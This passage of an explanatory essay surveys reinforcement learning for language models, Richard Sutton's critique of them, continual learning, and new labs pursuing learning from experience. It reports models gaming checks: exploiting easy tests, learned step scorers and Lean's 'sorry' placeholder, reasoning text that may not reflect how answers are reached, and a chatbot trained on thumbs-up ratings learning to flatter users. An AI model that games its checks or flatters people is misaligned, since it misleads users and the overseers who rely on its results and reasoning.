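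Models in 2026, though, can probably do more than their base models could do in a few hundred attempts. Yue and colleagues suggested that better exploration, more training and repeated interaction with an environment might overcome the limit they described.

### How models exploit faulty checks

A check is useful only to the extent that it matches what the developer wants. The first adversary that beat KataGo exploited the exact wording of the scoring rules, and the language model in Wen, Zhong and colleagues' programming experiment exploited a few easy tests.

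A check on the final answer has a similar gap, because it also rewards bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) measures two things that such a reward ignores. The first is whether the reasoning influences the answer, which the researchers test by cutting it off at different points and measuring how much the model's answer changes. The second is whether the reasoning supports the answer, which they test by asking another model to work out the answer from the reasoning alone. They conclude that rewarding only the outcome does not ensure either, and they try adding both measures to the reward. Monitoring a model by reading its reasoning can therefore be unreliable, since the text may have little to do with how the model reached its answer.

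An obvious remedy is to reward each step. This had given DeepSeek better results in its earlier work on mathematics, but it dropped the method for R1. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that it is hard to define a step or tell whether one is correct, and that the language model inevitably learns to exploit a second model trained to score its steps. DeepSeek therefore used only fixed rules to set rewards for reasoning tasks.

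Lean checks every step without a learned model, but the designers still had to close a loophole. Lean has a placeholder, "sorry", that lets people leave a gap in a proof and fill it in later. A program rewarded for finishing proofs could finish any proof by writing "sorry", so AlphaProof's environment rejects tactics that use it. The complete proof then goes to Lean's *kernel*, the small core program that makes the final check on every proof.

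### What still differs from Go

AlphaGo Zero could start from random play because even a random game of Go has a winner. A random string of tokens practically never solves a mathematics problem, so a language model needs pretraining on human text before it can get any reward. Yue and colleagues call this pretraining a double-edged sword. It makes sensible answers likely enough for RL to work, but it also makes most of the model's attempts resemble what people have already written.

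Go programs and language models also differ in how they get training tasks. A Go program that plays itself automatically gets new positions at the right level. A language model needs problems that are neither trivial nor hopeless, and most of these still derive from problems people wrote. AlphaProof's 80 million statements came from about a million human problems, although it also practiced on variants of a hard problem, which shows that a system can also generate useful tasks for itself.

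Some checks are also too slow. A program can score a finished game of Go almost instantly, but testing a change to a large piece of software can take a long time. Guo and colleagues say this is why they used little RL for software engineering, where R1 was hardly better than DeepSeek's earlier chatbot.

Many tasks have no exact check. Guo and colleagues expect machines to surpass people at anything a verifier can evaluate, however hard it is for humans, but they consider RL an unsolved problem for tasks such as writing. For those, DeepSeek relied on human examples and only a few hundred steps of RL. Some mathematical judgments also lack an exact check. Lean can establish that a theorem is true, but not that it is interesting or beautiful. Hubert and colleagues say that how to give AI a sense of these qualities is an open research question, and they expect moving from solving problems to building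 theories with new concepts to be particularly challenging.

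## Do language models learn from experience in Sutton's sense?

Sutton thinks language models don't learn from experience, although his own methods helped to train them. He uses "experience" to mean acting, seeing the result and adjusting. In September 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that language models learn instead from examples of what a person did in some situation. In that interview, *Richard Sutton*, and in later talks, he argues that imitating text gives a system no goal, that the system gets no feedback from the world on whether it was right, and that its weights stop changing once people start to use it.

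The complaints about goals and feedback apply to pretraining but not to the RL that follows it. The complaint about frozen weights applies to nearly every chatbot and is much harder to answer.

### The bitter lesson

These complaints reflect a view of AI's history that Sutton (2019) set out in *The Bitter Lesson*. Looking back over 70 years of research, he concluded that general methods that can use ever more computation eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. Built-in knowledge helps at first and pleases the researchers, but then progress levels off, while computation keeps getting cheaper. In 1997 a chess program based on massive search beat Kasparov, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program an understanding of chess. The same pattern followed in Go 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge about words and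 the human vocal tract. Sutton names search and learning as two methods that seem to keep improving however much computation they use.

Many developers read Sutton's essay as an argument for language models, which get better with more computation. Sutton told Patel that he expects them to become another example of the mistake the essay describes. Internet text let developers use enormous amounts of computation, but it is human knowledge and its supply is limited. Systems that get their data from experience could keep improving.

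Patel asked why developers can't start with a language model and add learning from experience afterwards. Sutton agreed that this is possible in principle, but said that in practice it "has always turned out to be bad" because people get locked into the approach based on human knowledge. He admitted that this explanation was speculation. He also called the bitter lesson an observation about one 70-year period, which doesn't have to hold for the next 70 years.

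### Goals and feedback

Sutton likes the computer scientist John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals". When Patel suggested that a language model's goal is to predict the next token, Sutton replied that this can't be a goal because the prediction doesn't influence anything. He is right that predictions have no influence in pretraining, because the next token of the training text is the same whatever the model predicts.

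Sutton argues that without a goal there is no right thing to say, so the model can't find out whether it was right. For the same reason, he rejects the idea that pretraining supplies a "prior", a first guess for later learning to improve. In his view, a guess has to be about something the system can check. In RL, the right action is the one that brings reward, so prior knowledge about it makes sense.

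Patel objected that a model can predict how a user will reply if asked. Sutton agreed that it would answer the question, but said it wouldn't be surprised if the user replied differently. He uses "surprise" to mean a change in the system, such as the correction that follows a TD error.

Developers add both missing things in the RL stage. InstructGPT got a reward for its own answers, and its value network learned from TD errors, which are surprise in Sutton's sense. DeepSeek-R1-Zero got a reward for correct answers. When Patel brought up models that had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, Sutton conceded that they could have the goal of finding a proof. But he called mathematics a special case. The consequences of a step in a proof follow from known rules, whereas a system has to learn the consequences of a physical action by observing them.

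### Weights that stop changing

Suppose an assistant writes invoices for a company, and a client rejects one because the order number is missing. An actor–critic program would treat the rejection as a low reward and adjust its weights before the next invoice. A chatbot's weights would not change. It can correct this invoice if the user complains, but it will leave out the number again in a new conversation unless someone has saved the instruction for it. Its developer may later train a new version on thousands of such conversations.

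In the 2026 Sequoia Capital interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton finds it strange that anyone expects PhD-level expertise from a system that no longer learns. He objects to the term *continual learning* because he considers all learning continual.

AlphaGo's weights also stayed fixed during a match, and AlphaGo Zero learned for 40 days and then stopped. Fixed weights are therefore no reason to rank ChatGPT below AlphaGo. But they are less of a limitation in Go, where the rules never change and a program can practise beforehand most of what it will meet in a match.

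Sutton and Javed, his former student, argue that such preparation is impossible in the real world. Their *big world hypothesis* is that the world is vastly more complex than any agent in it, if only because it contains many other agents. No training run can cover all of it in advance, so an agent has to keep adapting to the part it is in. A new employee similarly becomes useful by learning how the company works and what its clients like.

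One of the interviewers objected that several companies had successfully trained self-driving cars mostly in simulation. Javed replied that engineers had to notice and fix every difference between the simulation and the road. He would rather have the agent learn its own simulation and correct it from experience. His description of the engineers' work is fair, but it also implies that the method works when a task is valuable enough to pay for that work.

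### What makes continual learning difficult?

A developer could run a gradient step after every conversation, but this risks *catastrophic forgetting*, in which training on something new damages what the network learned earlier.

Suppose a tiny network predicts delivery times in days as w₁ + w₂x, where x is 1 for islands and 0 for the mainland. It has learned that mainland deliveries take 1 day, so w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0. It then trains on a series of island orders that each take 3 days. Both weights affect the island prediction equally, so gradient steps raise both by the same amount, until w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 1. The island prediction is now correct, but the mainland prediction has risen from 1 day to 2.

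Training on island and mainland orders together would have given w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 2, which is right for both. This is why developers use large, mixed batches. According to Javed, the coding tool Cursor updates its autocomplete model this way, with data from many users at once. He counts this as continual learning, so not every model in use is frozen. But a user who wants to teach the model something personal competes with 100,000 others, and an agent with a single stream of experience has no mixed batch to train on.

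Sutton calls forgetting "totally curable" and proposes two remedies. One is to give every weight its own step size, which the network also learns. If w₁ had a step size close to 0, the island orders would change only w₂, and both predictions would be correct. In a large network, a new example would change the few weights that need to change and barely move the rest.

The other remedy addresses a different problem, the loss of variety in a network's weights. The weights start out random, and training makes them less varied, which leaves less for later learning to build on. *Continual backprop*, which Sutton and colleagues published in *Nature*, works like ordinary training but keeps adding a few new units with random weights. Gradient steps then show which of the new units are useful.

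The two remedies have not yet produced a chatbot that learns while in use. Sutton hopes to combine them successfully "in the next couple years". Javed thinks developers would have to train a new language model from the start rather than apply the remedies to an existing one, because the network has to learn its step sizes along with everything else.

### The era of experience

Sutton is less dismissive of language models in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025), which he wrote with David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo. They divide recent AI into periods. Programs such as AlphaZero learned in simulations with a precise reward, but this approach never extended to open-ended problems. Language models then gained breadth from human data but lost the ability to discover knowledge for themselves. In the coming era, agents would have both breadth and the ability to discover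 knowledge. They would learn over months or years, act on the world directly and not only through conversation, and plan by predicting the consequences of their actions.

Silver and Sutton write that this transition "may have already started", and they cite AlphaProof and DeepSeek's work on reasoning as examples. So they count RL with verifiable rewards as learning from experience, even when the model was first trained on human text.

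Silver and Sutton place RLHF on the other side because its reward is a "prejudgement". A labeller decides whether an answer looks good without seeing what happens when somebody acts on it. They want *grounded* rewards, which measure consequences. An expert who rates a cake recipe is prejudging it, while a person who bakes the cake and reports how it tasted gives a grounded reward. They argue that prejudgement limits the system, which can't discover a better strategy if the rater fails to appreciate it.

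They also write that RLHF "side-stepped the need for value functions" by using human experts. This is true of later methods such as RLOO, but InstructGPT's training used a value network.

Grounding a reward doesn't make it safe to optimise. Silver and Sutton's list of possible signals includes "likes", and the thumbs-up ratings used in the GPT-4o update came from the people who had received the answers. OpenAI believes those ratings helped make the model flatter its users. Silver and Sutton propose a reward function that combines several signals and changes with feedback. For the goal "improve my fitness", it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps, and the mix would change depending on how satisfied the user was. This would help if the program started to maximise steps at the expense of sleep, but less so if it learned to make the user feel satisfied without improving their fitness. Silver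 and Sutton concede that perfect alignment isn't guaranteed.

Another difficulty is that some rewards take years to arrive. Patel's example was a founder who gets paid only when the company is sold, perhaps ten years later. Sutton's answer was TD learning. If signing a large customer raises the estimated chance of success from 5% to 8%, that increase immediately reinforces whatever led to the deal. Karpathy (2025), in *Animals vs Ghosts*, is not convinced and suspects that people do something other than RL here. TD learning needs a value function that is already roughly right, and nobody founds enough companies to learn one by trial and error alone.

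### Is pretraining a good place to start?

*Animals vs Ghosts* is Karpathy's reply to the interview. He agrees with Sutton that today's language models depend on people at every stage, from the text they are trained on to the RL tasks that engineers choose. But he doubts that a program could learn everything from experience alone, and he questions the two usual examples of such learning.

Karpathy considers Go so simple and closed that AlphaZero's success at it reveals little about the real world. He calls the game a harder version of noughts and crosses. Sutton also draws on animals, and told Patel that understanding a squirrel would take us "almost all the way" to understanding human intelligence. Karpathy points out that a zebra can run within a few dozen minutes of being born, which it couldn't do if it had to start by twitching its muscles at random, as an untrained policy would. Evolution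 has given it a good starting point. Developers can't rerun evolution, but they can train a model on text from the internet, so Karpathy calls pretraining "our crappy evolution". RL can then improve the pretrained model.

*On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy* summarises an objection that Patel later put to Karpathy. Evolution has to fit everything into about 3 gigabytes of DNA, so it passes on a way of learning more than it passes on knowledge. This weakens the analogy with pretraining, which stores a huge number of facts. But the zebra shows that DNA can also carry some finished skills.

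Karpathy and Sutton disagree partly about where a system should get the information it learns from. Turing had already noted that a reward carries little information, and Karpathy thinks that billions of weights need a much richer signal, which they can get by predicting text that people wrote. Sutton would instead have an agent predict what it will see and hear next, so that it can learn from every observation. The reward is only a small part of what such an agent learns from. Both therefore want a system to learn mostly by prediction.

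They agree that animals don't learn by supervised learning. Sutton said nobody can show a child which muscles to move to say "Paris", so the child has to find out by trying. Patel brought up the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that nobody could work out alone how to hunt a seal in the Arctic and prepare it safely, so young people have to imitate their elders. Sutton accepted this but called imitation a small addition to trial and error. Karpathy suggests a closer equivalent for language models, which would be RL rather than imitation: the model would get a worked example in its prompt, attempt the problem, and be rewarded for a correct answer.

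The evidence so far favours starting with human text, at least for language, since even DeepSeek-R1-Zero needed a pretrained model.

Sutton's position also sounded milder in 2026 than in the interview with Patel, where he said that language models start "in the wrong place". He told Sequoia that there is "nothing wrong with prior knowledge", and Javed said that developers can do as much pretraining as they want. Sutton and Javed object that the learning stops afterwards.

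### Learning within a conversation

A language model can adapt without changing its weights. It often does a new task better when the prompt contains a few examples, and it can drop an approach to a mathematics problem when that approach fails. Patel raised this as a counterexample, and Karpathy thinks Sutton never fully responded to it. Karpathy adds that many developers now give models memory files, where they can save notes for later conversations. With such a file, the assistant in the invoice example could note the client's wish and follow it next time. A comment on *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* makes the general point that a whole system can learn continually even if the language model inside it never changes.

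Silver and Sutton's essay supports this reply. In a footnote, they define an RL algorithm as one that adapts its behaviour from experience by trial and error, and say that adaptation "may happen by any means", including within the context. By that definition, an assistant that tries something, sees it fail and tries something else is learning from experience, even though its weights stay fixed.

Sutton and Javed gave a stricter answer in 2026. Javed said that new context changes the model's state but not the model, which only uses what it had already learned to do with such information. Sutton wants a model to keep forming new concepts after training by changing its weights, as it does during training. Javed gave the example of people who lose the sense of where their limbs are and can no longer walk. Some learn to walk again over two or three years by watching their feet. It is hard to imagine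 a written note doing the same, though a note is enough for the invoice. Most of what an assistant has to learn in an office probably lies between these two cases, and how much of it notes can cover is an open question.

### What do the discoveries show?

If language models could only imitate people, Claude couldn't have helped the mathematician Levent Alpöge prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. Sutton's criticism is of "ordinary" generative AI, which doesn't evaluate its own output, and not of every system that contains a language model. In a speech, *Richard Sutton: AI Creativity and Discovery*, he describes discovery as a process with three steps: produce varied ideas, evaluate them and keep the best. He argues that RL and search have this process and that supervised learning doesn't. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*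 reports that he explicitly exempts AlphaProof and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, because they have additional features that make them capable of "true discovery".

A proof that Lean has checked therefore fits Sutton's theory. The discoveries count more against his view of where learning should start. AlphaProof and Claude both learned from human text or code first, and no program that started without either has proved comparable theorems. The bitter lesson allows for this too, because Sutton predicts that human knowledge will help in the short term. He doesn't say when the progress should level off, which makes the lesson hard to test.

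### Oak Lab and Ineffable Intelligence

Sutton and Silver have each founded a company to try their approach. On 13 July 2026, Sutton and Javed announced that they were leaving Keen Technologies, game developer John Carmack's AI company, to start Oak Lab. Sutton calls current deep learning "weak and inefficient" and says it needs "fundamentally new ideas" (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*). Oak Lab's algorithms are meant to learn from each moment as it happens, without storing or replaying data (*AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*, 2026). AlphaGo Zero, by contrast, stored its games and trained on them later.

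The company's long-term goal is an agent with a trillion weights that learns and plans on 20 watts, about the power of a human brain. Javed admits that this is impossible with current technology, since just storing the weights in memory would probably take more than that. Sutton expects efficiency to double every 18 months, which would make it about 100 times higher in ten years. On that assumption, the agent would have to run on 2,000 watts today to reach 20 watts in ten years.

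The name stands for "options and knowledge" (钟, 2026, *年近70，强化学习之父Sutton创业成立Oak Lab，向LLM范式宣战*). An *option* is an action that extends over time, such as taking a flight. The agent should discover useful options for itself, learn what they lead to and plan with them. Sutton told Sequoia that no system yet learns a model of the world and then plans with it. That claim is too strong, because MuZero did both. Javed makes the narrower claim that no system does this with abstractions it discovered itself. This is easier to defend, because MuZero's model predicts the result of only one action at a time.

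Silver left DeepMind and founded Ineffable Intelligence in London. In April 2026 it raised $1.1 billion in Europe's largest seed round so far, at a valuation of $5.1 billion. According to Cooley's *Ineffable Intelligence Announces $1.1 Billion Seed Financing* (2026), the company aims to create a "superlearner" that discovers all knowledge from its own experience. Sequoia Capital, one of the two lead investors, describes the approach in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* as RL with no pretraining and no human data. In September the company added six co-founders, four of them from DeepMind. Kahn's *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’* (2026) reports that Junhyuk Oh, who will run its RL work, was among the first to use AI to discover new RL algorithms.

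Ineffable's plan more directly tests whether a general system can learn without human text, while Oak Lab's tests whether a system can keep learning while in use. Ineffable's funding is evidence that investors trust Silver, but not that the method works outside games. Early results may not be strong evidence either. Javed expects any new approach of this kind to perform worse than language models at first, and he says this is why the large AI companies won't try it.
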